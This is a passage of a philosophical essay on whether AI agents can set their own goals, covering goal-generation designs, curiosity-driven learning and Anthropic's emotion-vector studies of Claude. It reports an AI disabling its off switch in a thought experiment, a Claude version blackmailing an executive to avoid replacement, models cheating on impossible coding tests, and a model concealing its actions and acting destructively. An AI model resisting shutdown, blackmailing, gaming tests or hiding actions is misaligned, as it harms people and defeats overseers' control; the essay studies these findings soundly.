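This seems wrong for some agents. A boy who wants a particular guitar may start to want money, and a desire for money can direct his behaviour in many situations that most people wouldn't associate with a guitar. Jebari and Lundborg could reply that his desire for the guitar was productive all along, because it could produce the desire for money. But that would make their claim nearly true by definition. AlphaZero probably stays narrow because it can represent only board positions and choose only moves, which limits its beliefs and actions as much as its desires.

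*Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on artificial superintelligence*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises the question of how an AI could have acquired its first desire if desires come only from other desires. According to the post, an agent can gain a desire by working out that something would help it achieve what it already wants, or a process can modify the agent. Before training, a program for the video game StarCraft has random settings and no desires. A second program, the optimiser, adjusts the settings until the first program reliably tries to win. The desire came from within if the two programs count as one agent, and from outside if they count as two. The post treats this choice as arbitrary.

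Jebari and Lundborg can answer that a programmer still decided to reward winning. But a programmer who specifies a reward doesn't fully determine the resulting goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for getting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, which it had learned to head for instead. The agent's goal came from outside, as the regress argument requires, but nobody had chosen it.

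*Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) reports that Sloman also thought an agent sometimes comes to value a subgoal as an end because it has lost the information about why it adopted it. For instance, a man who starts saving for retirement may still be saving at 90, when he has nothing left to save for. A program that stored its goals but deleted its reasons for them could likewise keep pursuing a subgoal that no longer served its original purpose.

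### Gros's case for emotional control

Even if every agent needs an unchosen standard, some kinds of standard might work much better than others. Moss (2016), in *Genes, affect, and reason*, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that most AI researchers think freely behaving robots will need something like emotions just to know what to do next. The physicist Claudius Gros (2011), in *Emotional control*, calls the difficulty of choosing one course of action from countless possibilities the *motivational problem*, and argues that a highly developed AI will need emotional control to solve it.

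One alternative is to give the agent a single utility function, which scores every possible outcome, and have it always pick the action with the best expected score. Gros accepts that this works for limited tasks such as chess but doubts that it could work for an agent that has to cope with almost anything. Such an agent would know only a tiny fraction of the facts about the world, and predicting the consequences of its actions would take more time and computing power than it had, however powerful it was.

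Gros thinks brains solve the problem approximately. Chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin spread through large areas of the brain and change how it operates, for example by shifting an animal from concentrating on one task to exploring. These changes are slow compared with the firing of neurons, and they determine what the animal tries to achieve for the time being. A father playing chess against a rival tries to win, but when he plays his young daughter he may try to lose without her noticing. Gros thinks the father's emotions select which aim he pursues.

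Emotions guide behaviour because each has a preferred level. An angry person tries things that might make her less angry, and gets an internal reward when one of them works. Gros concludes that advanced AI systems will probably have "true" synthetic emotions. He finds it implausible that a superintelligent robot would wait without emotion until its human boss gave it a task.

Gros argues for functional emotions and sets aside what emotions feel like. He makes a reasonable case that an agent with limited time needs shortcuts and several modes of operation, but his case that it therefore needs emotions is weaker. Every advanced intelligence he considers has emotional control, but all of them are animals with a common ancestry, so they may share one solution among many. Dörner's Psi program uses a short formula to choose between aims, and its designers could add a rule for switching to exploration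 when nothing is urgent.

Gros also admits that it is unclear what distinguishes emotional control from the brain's other ways of adjusting its settings. He suggests that only emotional control has a preferred level of activation. But if a preferred level is enough for emotion, a robot that tries to keep its battery at 80% already has an emotion, and the requirement that advanced AI have emotion is very easy to meet. If emotion requires something more, Gros needs to explain why an agent needs that extra part to select its goals.

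An agent with emotions would still need an outside source for its goals. Gros thinks that genes encode the basic system of emotional control, so evolution, not the person, set what counts as too angry or too bored.

### A fixed cost

In proposed designs for self-directed agents, the standard the agent didn't choose is usually easy to find. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put it in a single component called the cost module, which has two parts. The *intrinsic cost* measures how bad the agent's current state is, and learning can't change how it does this. The *critic* learns to predict future intrinsic costs. To choose an action, the agent uses a model of the world to predict the results of different actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

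For example, a designer could make a household robot's intrinsic cost rise when its battery runs low or when a person nearby shows signs of pain. The robot might learn that people get hurt when they trip over toys, and so start tidying them away. Nobody would have given it the goal of tidying, but that goal would depend entirely on the cost the designer wrote.

LeCun expects such agents to have the equivalent of emotions, produced by the intrinsic cost or by the critic's prediction of it. In his design, then, emotions result from a fixed standard and an ability to predict, so the agent doesn't need them as a separate component before it can have goals.

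### Motives that generate goals

Other agents, such as the one for which Norman and Long proposed alarms, create their goals from several motives. In *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) use greed to explain how a motive differs from a goal. Greed doesn't specify a particular state of the world, so it isn't a goal, but it can lead someone to adopt the goal of robbing a bank.

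One example is a robot on a car production line with three motives: achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Achievement normally leads it to generate goals of fitting tyres. When its power runs low, hunger leads it to generate a goal of recharging, and when it is close to overheating, self-preservation leads it to pause.

In their later paper, Luck and d'Inverno give each motive a strength, which may be fixed or change with circumstances. The agent calculates how well each set of goals from its store of known goals would serve its motives, given the goals it already has, and adopts the best set. Suppose that early in a shift, fitting a tyre is worth 6 points to the robot, recharging 2 and pausing 1, so it fits the tyre. Four hours later, recharging is worth 9, so it adopts the goal of recharging. It can also drop goals by a similar calculation, for example by abandoning the next tyre if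 that would serve its motives best.

Luck and d'Inverno say that agents with motives end an "infinite regress of goal adoption", in which each agent gets its goals from another. They call the robot autonomous because it generates its goals in response to its surroundings and nobody imposes them. But someone has to give the robot its motives and fill its store of goals, so it has considerable freedom over what to do next but very little over what motivates it. Its achievement motive, for example, is defined as fixing tyres onto cars, which is the job the factory needs done.

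### Curiosity as a rule

An agent may need more than a store of known goals if its designers can't foresee what it will encounter. Researchers have therefore tried to build agents with *intrinsic motivation*, which rewards them for learning whether or not it leads to anything useful. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) lists three main types, which reward an agent for observing something new, for failing to predict what happens, or for becoming more competent at achieving a goal.

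Rewarding an agent for failed predictions has an obvious disadvantage, because some things stay unpredictable however long the agent studies them. A robot might sit in front of a television showing random static and never leave. *Learning progress* avoids this by rewarding the fall in prediction error over a period of time:

learning progress = average error in the previous window − average error in the latest window

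Suppose a robot can practise predicting where a rolling ball will stop or which way a curtain will flutter. It measures its error over windows of 50 attempts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Average error, attempts 1–50 | Average error, attempts 51–100 | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Curtain | 90 | 89 | 1 |

A robot that sought out prediction errors would watch the curtain, where its error is higher, but one that seeks learning progress practises with the ball. After several hundred attempts, its error on the ball might fall only from 6 to 5. Its progress on the ball is then no better than on the curtain, so it looks for a third activity. The robot only has to subtract one average from another to make this switch, whereas a person in the same position might say she was bored.

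In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007), Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner tested such a system on a robot dog placed on a baby's play mat. The robot's behaviour was disorganised at first. Later it concentrated on more specific activities, such as biting an object that could be bitten, though the researchers had not told it what to practise or in what order.

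Similar methods now work with language models. Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a language-model agent that had to choose which goals to practise from a very large set. The agent learned to predict how likely it was to achieve each goal and how fast it was improving. It could apply what it learned about one goal to others with related meanings, so it didn't have to try them all. Of the methods tested, only this one enabled the agent to master a large and changing set of goals.

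The researchers had supplied the set, though, so the agent was choosing goals rather than inventing them. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, gave an agent more freedom by having GPT-4 propose its tasks in the video game Minecraft, based on what the agent had and where it was. The agent discovered 93% fewer items when the researchers replaced these tasks with random ones, so being able to set suitable goals was very useful to it. But the researchers had given it the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible, much as Szeider had told his agents to explore.

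### Needs and missions

Curious robots tend to get distracted. Baldassarre and colleagues point out that a home offers a robot endless opportunities to learn, most of them irrelevant to its owner. A robot that seeks surprising events might break glass repeatedly, and one that seeks novelty might look inside a visitor's bag.

Baldassarre and colleagues propose the Purpose Framework to direct such robots. A *purpose* is what a designer or user wants from the robot, such as sorting fruit into different containers. The robot has an internal version of the purpose, which they call a desire. The desire is general enough to apply in different places, and the robot turns it into specific goals for each one. In one kitchen the goal might be to put bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case, and in another, to put apples in a pot and pears on a plate.

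If a designer builds a desire into a robot, Baldassarre and colleagues call it a *need*. A robot might need to keep its battery charged, or need a collection of fruit pictures to learn to recognise fruit. If the robot acquires a desire through learning, they call it a *mission*. For example, it might watch its owner put away the shopping and ask questions until it works out that she wants her fruit sorted.

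Baldassarre and colleagues note that learning a mission requires some built-in criterion, even though missions look like the best candidates for goals that the robot acquires for itself. The criterion may be a need or may be implicit in how the robot learns. Without one, the robot would have no reason to treat its owner's habits as something to help with rather than just as facts about the kitchen. This illustrates step 5 of the regress argument. The robot still has a lot to work out, because the same criterion could lead to fruit sorting in one home and feeding the cat in another.

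### Whose goal is it?

People didn't choose all their own standards either. Hunger, sensitivity to pain and fondness for their children came from natural selection, and much of the rest came from their upbringing. If a goal from outside couldn't be an agent's own, hardly anyone would have goals of their own.

Evolved goals need not benefit the creature that has them. Moss mentions female salmon, which exhaust themselves to death in order to reproduce. Jebari and Lundborg themselves describe natural selection as a kind of "programmer".

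Moss argues that people and robots differ deeply because human goals depend on hormones, bodies and a history of courtship and childrearing, whereas a robot has narrow subgoals that a programmer picked. A robot in charge of a playground might tell a running child to stop in case she fell. Her mother would know that running is also fun and good for her, and would weigh that against the risk. This difference is a reason to expect robots to have different goals from people, and perhaps to misunderstand human ones, but it doesn't show that robots have no goals. The robot could have a wider set of goals that included the child's enjoyment.

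A robot's goals may be its own even if a programmer gave it those goals for the programmer's own purposes. Natural selection has no such purposes, but parents do. Suppose a baker brings up two daughters to take over his shop. Ruth gets up at four only because he phones her, and stays in bed when he stops phoning. Nadia gets up without a call, changes the recipes when flour is short, saves for a second oven, and would keep baking if her father decided to sell. He planned both careers, but running the bakery seems to be Nadia's goal in a way that it isn't Ruth's.

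Nadia's goal no longer depends on her father's prompting. It also leads her to adopt other goals, and she can weigh it against the rest of what she cares about. None of these differences concerns where the goal came from. She may keep the goal because she loves baking, but a machine might keep and act on a goal for some other reason.

Luck and d'Inverno draw a similar distinction. They define an agent so broadly that a cup counts as one while it holds somebody's coffee. Its goal is whatever its user wants it for. An autonomous agent adopts another agent's goal only if doing so serves its own motives. By this test, the tyre-fitting robot has some goals of its own, even though its motives came from a designer. Many chatbots are somewhere between the cup and the robot. They adopt most of the goals that users give them, refuse some, and usually drop a goal when the conversation ends.

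Some people think an agent must also recognise a goal as its own. *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that starts with no information about its goals. It observes its actions and their results, then works out what it seems to be trying to achieve, such as stacking one block on another. It also learns what each action requires and which steps must come first. It can then explain an earlier action by what that action contributed to the goal. Botelho and colleagues call this a *cold* concern because the program has information about what matters to it but no accompanying sensation.

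Critics had argued that only living things can have motives of their own, because only they need to survive. Botelho and colleagues answer that simple organisms such as bacteria also just follow rules, set by physical forces. This answers the view that rule-following excludes motives, but it is not evidence that a particular program has them.

Recognising a goal doesn't seem to make it the agent's own. Botelho and colleagues allow that a system could see itself as having goals that have no effect on its behaviour, as a man might sincerely call himself ambitious but never apply for anything. A dog that spends ten minutes trying to open a cupboard door presumably has the goal of getting food without thinking of itself as having goals.

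The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), emphasised a further ability, to want or not want one's own desires to lead to action. A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish that the craving would not make her smoke. Few machines clearly have this important ability. But it doesn't free people from the regress, since the smoker judges her craving by standards that also came from somewhere.

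### Would a machine without feeling stay passive?

The regress argument supports Slingerland's view that a machine's direction has to come from something else. Some people go further and conclude that a machine without feelings would do only what people told it to.

A *final goal* is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one that it pursues because it serves another goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems with almost any final goal would tend to adopt certain instrumental goals unless their designers prevented it. They would try to keep working, keep their final goals unchanged and get more resources, because a system that has been switched off, reprogrammed or left short of resources is less likely to achieve its original goal.

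Suppose a robot gets 1 point if it delivers a cup of coffee and 0 if it doesn't. If it sets off immediately, there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, so its expected score is 0.9. If it first disables its off switch, no one can switch it off, but the delay gives it a 2% chance of arriving too late, so its expected score is 0.98. The robot therefore disables the switch, without needing to fear being switched off. If the designer subtracts 0.2 points for interfering with the switch, the expected score for that plan falls to 0.78 and the robot leaves the switch alone, but the designer has to have thought of this in advance.

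The physicist Max Tegmark described a computer game in which a character scores points by saving sheep but can be killed by a wolf, and suggested that a program playing it would learn to preserve itself. Jebari and Lundborg object that the program only learns which sequence of left, right, up and down moves brings the highest score, and would not have learned to avoid a different predator if one appeared.

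Jebari and Lundborg are probably right that a simple game-playing program would not develop a desire for self-preservation. Omohundro's argument applies to an agent that can represent the possibility of being switched off, predict how this would affect its goal, and act to prevent it. A thermostat can do none of these. Jebari and Lundborg accept that an instruction to maximise the number of paper clips in the world might lead to such a desire.

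Omohundro's "almost any" also allows for exceptions. The reply on the Alignment Forum mentions the goal of never taking any action, which a rock would achieve. An agent whose only final goal was to wait for instructions might be equally passive, though it could have a reason to stop people from turning it off. An agent that cares only about the next ten seconds has little reason to acquire money.

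The argument doesn't explain how an agent gets its first final goal, so it is not an objection to the regress. It does show that lacking feelings doesn't necessarily make an agent passive. Once people give a capable agent a goal, the agent may adopt others that they did not give it and would not want it to have. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that AI agents have already pursued an aim that nobody had assigned to them.

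The coffee robot is also a problem for Baumeister, who thinks machines aren't dangerous because, unlike living things, they don't care what happens to them. The robot doesn't care what happens to it except when that affects the coffee, but it still disables its off switch.

### Who sets priorities in AI research

AI companies now delegate much of their own research to AI agents, so it is possible to see which decisions people still make. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had built what it called an automated research intern, which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It added that "People still set our research priorities" and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

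OpenAI also sorted the output of its coding agents by type of work. Every category of research work grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

These figures are consistent with the view that machines can't set priorities, but they aren't strong evidence for it. OpenAI says it wants its automated researchers to work under human supervision, so people may be making these decisions partly because the company wants them to. The machines may be able to set priorities but not have been given the chance.

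Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude, the company's AI model, can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose. In one project, agents running on Claude studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how far the agents closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents closed 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the results, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

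Anthropic also tested smaller decisions about direction. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step. It preferred the choice of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when people had gone wrong, so this doesn't show that the models have better judgement than researchers. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative, though it depends on Claude being a fair judge.

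Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from companies' patchy, voluntary disclosures.

Even if the figures are accurate, they concern a different ability from the one in the regress argument. When a team decides what to build next quarter, it is mostly choosing instrumental goals, since the company already wants better models. A machine that chose badly might lack experience or good predictions rather than a final goal of its own. Anthropic considers it possible that more data and computing power can't produce good research judgement, but also possible that such judgement is just another skill that models lack for a time and then acquire. If models acquired it through ordinary training, that would count against the idea that they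 had lacked it because they lacked feelings, unless the training had also given them something that works like emotion.

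## Emotion-like states and preferences in language models

Premise 4 of the common argument, that machines have neither desires nor emotions, is easiest to believe of a thermostat, whose designers specified every part. Developers don't write a language model's behaviour line by line. They don't build in hunger or fear either, but the model learns to predict text that people wrote, and emotions affect what people write. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives the example of an angry customer, who writes a different message from a satisfied one. A model that represents the customer's anger should predict the message better.

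Developers then train the model to play the part of an assistant. They can specify that the assistant should be helpful and honest, but not how it should act in every situation. Anthropic suggests that the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people, much as a method actor draws on beliefs about a character's emotions. A model could therefore acquire something that works like emotion without anyone intending it. It would still differ from Solms and colleagues' agent, since its mistakes don't threaten its survival.

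### How Anthropic found emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for states like this inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a model reads or writes, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers looked for a pattern in these numbers for each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate":

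1. *Write.* For each emotion, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion.
2. *Record.* The researchers fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. *Subtract.* They subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left what was distinctive about each one.
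4. *Clean up.* They removed the main patterns of variation that also appear in emotionally neutral text.

The result is an *emotion vector*, a direction in the space of possible activations. If each token's activation had only two numbers, and the activations averaged (5, 3) for the stories about desperation and (4, 1) for all the stories, the vector for "desperate" would be (1, 2) before the last step.

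The vectors respond to more than emotional words. One test varied only the dose of Tylenol (paracetamol) that a user mentioned having taken. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. The vectors' activity just before a reply also predicted the reply's emotional content, with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for their activity at the end of the user's message.

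### Sixty-four activities

To find out whether the vectors affect preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked the model which it would prefer in each pair, presenting every pair in both orders. They summarised its 4,032 answers as Elo scores, a rating system borrowed from chess, in which an activity's score depends on how often it is chosen and on the ratings of the activities it is chosen over. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

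The researchers then measured each vector's activation while the model read about each activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector had a correlation of 0.71 with the Elo scores, and activation of the "hostile" vector had a correlation of −0.74. These correlations don't show that the vectors influence the choices. Fraud, for example, could activate the "hostile" vector while the model rejects it for another reason, such as its training to refuse harmful requests.

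The researchers therefore *steered* the model by adding a vector to its activations as it read about half of the activities, and left it unsteered for the rest. Steering with "blissful" raised the Elo ratings of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with another would now win about 77% of them with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors they tested, the size of the shift closely matched each vector's earlier correlation with preference.

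This is good evidence that the vectors can affect which activity the model says it prefers, but it is less clear that they do so by making an activity more attractive. Adding the "hostile" vector to a request to format a table might instead change how the model interprets the request, much as a sinister tone of voice can make a harmless offer sound like a threat.

### Blackmail and cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested how the vectors affect the model's behaviour. In one evaluation, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from company emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. According to Anthropic, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time in a set of scenarios like this one, though the released version rarely does.

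Steering with "desperate" made blackmail more common, and "calm" made it less common. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report a blackmail rate of 72% when steering increased "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and 0% when it did the opposite.

Other vectors had less predictable effects. Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail. Williams (2026) points out in *Do bots feel bad?* that steering with either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so an emotion's pleasantness alone can't explain the results.

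In another evaluation, the model had to write code that passed a set of tests, although no honest solution could pass them all. One task was to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only on the test cases, and fell once the shortcut passed. Steering with "desperate" made such cheating more common, and steering with "calm" made it less common. Reducing "calm" increased cheating and produced outbursts in capital letters in the model's reasoning. Increasing "desperate" raised cheating by just as much, but the reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical.

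The "desperate" vector also became active during a long coding session when the model noticed that it was using up its token budget. Nicole Rust explains in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* that the model then reasoned that it needed to be efficient and get on with the remaining tasks. This resembles the interrupts that Simon identified with emotion. But it is a single observation from a run without steering, so the vector may not have contributed to the change of plan.

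### Do other models have them?

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated part of the study with two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In Claude, the main dimension along which the vectors differ had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The best correlations in the two small models were 0.76 and 0.83. The match with arousal, or how intense an emotion is, was weaker than in Claude and depended on which model had written the stories.

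van der Ben and colleagues didn't steer their models, but other researchers have steered similar ones. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports shifts in the expected direction in all nine models tested, including GPT-2. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that vectors derived from images selectively changed the emotion that three models predicted. Emotion vectors are evidently not peculiar to Claude.

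Extracting a vector, however, is weak evidence of anything like emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) describes a version of the story test that used static word vectors, which represent a word by the same numbers in every sentence. Averaging the vectors for the words in a story picked the right emotion out of 12 for 41–51% of stories on new topics, compared with about 8% by guessing, even though the story writer had been forbidden to name the emotion. Nobody would say that a table of word vectors has emotions. This objection applies less to the steering results, because they concern what a model does.

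### Emotions or situations?

The effects of steering also have a rival explanation. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the vectors track situations that people happen to describe in emotional language. Desperate characters in stories have often run out of options, and they often take extreme measures. Adding the "desperate" vector might therefore make the model continue as if it were in such a situation.

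Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors once became more active as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris thinks this is odd if the vectors are emotions, because the model had achieved nothing. But people also feel satisfied with incorrect proofs that they think are right. A more awkward result for Anthropic is that the vectors' activity on the tasks Mythos Preview preferred was more consistently related to arousal (correlations of 0.35 to 0.43) than to pleasantness (−0.14 to 0.22).

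To decide between the two explanations, Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors during episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. Anthropic had analysed these episodes with a different tool, which detected patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion. If the emotion vectors stayed flat, something outside them would be causing the concealment. That finding would be useful to anyone hoping to catch misbehaviour by monitoring the vectors. It would not show that the vectors never work like emotions, since people can hide things calmly.

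The two explanations also overlap. Human fear usually tracks danger, which is a kind of situation, so a vector that tracks a situation could still work like an emotion. Whether it does depends on the vector's other effects.

### What Goldenberg and Gross think is missing

Goldenberg and Gross think the two core functions of an emotion are to interpret a situation and to reorganise how the agent responds. They don't require an emotion to involve a body or a conscious feeling. They accept that Claude partly performs the first function, because it flexibly detects the emotional significance of a conversation. But they think Claude's emotion vectors are learned concepts of emotions, not emotional states. One reason is that brain studies have not found a consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion, whereas Claude has a consistent vector for each.

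This comparison with the brain is not very persuasive when made by people who think emotions don't need a specific physical form. A better reason to call the vectors concepts is that Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model uses the same ones for its own replies, the user's emotions and characters in a story. Understanding that a character is afraid is different from being afraid. Williams calls the missing element *mineness*, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise holds that the strongest evidence is for emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

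Goldenberg and Gross's objection about the second function bears more directly on priorities. When a person becomes afraid, her attention narrows, she decides faster, and she is more prepared to flee. These changes last long enough to affect what she does, then fade. Goldenberg and Gross argue that nothing similar happens in Claude, because the structure of its computation is the same at every step. In their view, an emotion vector changes the output just as any other feature of the context would.

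Sofroniew and colleagues concede some of this. They found no emotional state that persists in the model's activations. The vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage or the next few words, although the model could track an emotion by attending to earlier tokens. They also say functional emotions may work quite differently from human ones and don't imply that the model experiences anything.

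Part of the dispute is about how many of an emotion's roles a state must play to count as a functional emotion. If playing some of them is enough, Claude has functional emotions, and premise 4 is false on that reading of "emotion". If the state must also be felt, the study provides no evidence for or against premise 4.

The rest of the dispute is about facts, and here Goldenberg and Gross claim more than they show. A processor can switch jobs in response to an interrupt without changing its circuits. Similarly, a language model does the same type of calculation at every step, but the weight it gives to each earlier token depends on what the tokens contain. An emotion vector could therefore change what the model attends to, but Goldenberg and Gross report no test of whether it does.

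There is some evidence that vectors can affect how long a model deliberates. Peiris reports that negative emotion vectors made Mythos Preview more likely to stop and think before a destructive action, while positive ones made destructive actions more common. But a vector for "perfectionist", a personality trait, had the same effect as the negative emotion vectors, so the effect isn't specific to emotion.

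There is also evidence that steering can affect a model's choices after it is switched off. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had open models write about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. They then had the models process the same text again, adding a pleasant or unpleasant vector only during the passages about one zone. They switched off the steering and asked the model to choose a zone. The text was identical in every condition, so only the stored results of the model's earlier calculations could change its choice. In five of the seven models, the more pleasant the steering had been, the more the model favoured the steered zone.

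The lasting effect doesn't seem to be specific to the model, though. When the passages described visits by someone called Maya, steering changed the model's own choice by about as much. It also changed which zone the model expected Sam to choose, even though Sam had never visited either. The steering seems to have given the zone something like a good or bad reputation, rather than giving the model a memory of having felt good or bad there.

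### An experiment that could decide it

Suppose an agent is sorting 40 customer emails, and the twelfth mentions a smell of gas. Researchers could measure how much weight the model gives that email while processing later ones, how much it reasons before acting, and whether it stops sorting to raise the alarm. They could also measure how soon these changes fade once someone reports that the leak is fixed.

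The researchers would then repeat the test while removing the "afraid" vector from the model's activations at every step, and again while removing an unrelated vector. They would need to remove the vector, not just add more of it, because a vector that changes behaviour when researchers inject it may do little in an ordinary run. Varying the task would also help. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) suggests that such a state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it, and that several measures of it should agree.

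If the model narrowed its attention and promptly broke off its task with the "afraid" vector, but not without it, it would show much of the reorganisation that Goldenberg and Gross ask for. If it dealt with the gas just as well without the vector, they would be right that this vector doesn't function as an emotion. However, that result wouldn't help defenders of premise 3, because the model would have prioritised the gas without the vector. They would have to argue that some other emotion-like state had taken over.

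### Are a model's preferences consistent?

A model could have priorities whether or not its emotion vectors help to set them. One sign that it has priorities is that its choices are consistent with a single ranking. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no such ranking exists.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between hypothetical outcomes. According to Berg and Kaiser, the study found that larger models had more coherent preferences. By contrast, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, found that models had some graded preferences about outcomes specific to AI, but that these were often incoherent. Perhaps models are more consistent on topics people often write about.

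Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wellbeing*, extended this work to conversations. Williams describes how they showed a model two transcripts, laid out as if it had taken part in both, and asked which experience had made it happier. They then gave each conversation a *utility*, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, each utility has an average, μ, and a spread, σ. In a standard model of this type,

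probability of choosing A over B = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose A has an average of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, and B has an average of 0.4 and a spread of 0.8. The bottom of the fraction is then 1, and the probability is Φ(0.6), or about 73%. If one set of numbers predicts most of a model's choices, its preferences are fairly coherent.

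Ren and colleagues collected such choices from 56 models and found that they were reasonably coherent, especially in the larger models. But when the researchers asked models to rate conversations one at a time from 1 to 7, the ratings agreed only moderately with the choices (the average correlation was 0.47 across 42 models), though they agreed more closely in more capable models.

Williams objects that utilities can summarise choices without causing them. A researcher could work out from a commuter's journeys how much she values a seat on the train, but the commuter need not have that number in mind. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of a model's choices and found a direction in its activations that tracks how much it favours a task. Steering along this direction could make Gemma-3-27B choose a task it would otherwise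 have rejected.

Williams considers this the strongest evidence so far that a model compares options on an internal scale of value. However, removing the direction left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, so the direction is at most part of what produces them. Steering also did not have the effect in a larger Qwen model.

AlphaZero's estimates of chess positions suggest that even a complete scale of value need not be emotional. If models do choose using such a scale, there is a good case that they have desires in the thin sense.

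### From stated preferences to action

Language models can state preferences, such as for writing poetry over formatting tables. Several studies have tested whether preferences like this affect behaviour when something depends on the choice. Berg and Kaiser report that Keeling and colleagues (2024) found that several models gave up points in a game to avoid pain described in the instructions, and that the intensity of the pain affected their choices. Tagliabue and Dung (2025) found that a model's stated topic preferences often predicted its choices in a virtual environment, even when those choices carried a penalty.

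Ren and colleagues gave models a tool for ending a conversation. Models were more likely to use it in conversations with low utilities, though the link was much stronger in some models than in others. The models seemed to be escaping something unpleasant. Williams suggests another explanation, that models learn in training which topics are inappropriate. Judging a topic inappropriate could lead a model both to end the conversation and to say that it was less happy.

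These tests mostly involve single choices. A model with consistent preferences between pairs of options could still stop acting on them during a long task, as the small models in *BioBlue* did when they let one variable rise far above its target.

Berg and Kaiser tested whether one model, OLMo-2-32B, would act on its own state in conversations of several turns. They told the model that they were applying an "adjustment", without explaining what it did, and gave the model a tool to remove it. When the adjustment was strong negative steering, the model removed it on about 35% of turns, compared with 4–5% for positive steering and about 7% for random vectors. In one conversation, the model wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences, and removed the steering in the same turn. But the steering also affected what the model wrote, so it may have been reacting to its own gloomy text.

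That conversation also shows why asking a model about its state isn't enough. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that steered models rarely name the emotion researchers injected, although an outside reader can detect it in their answers.

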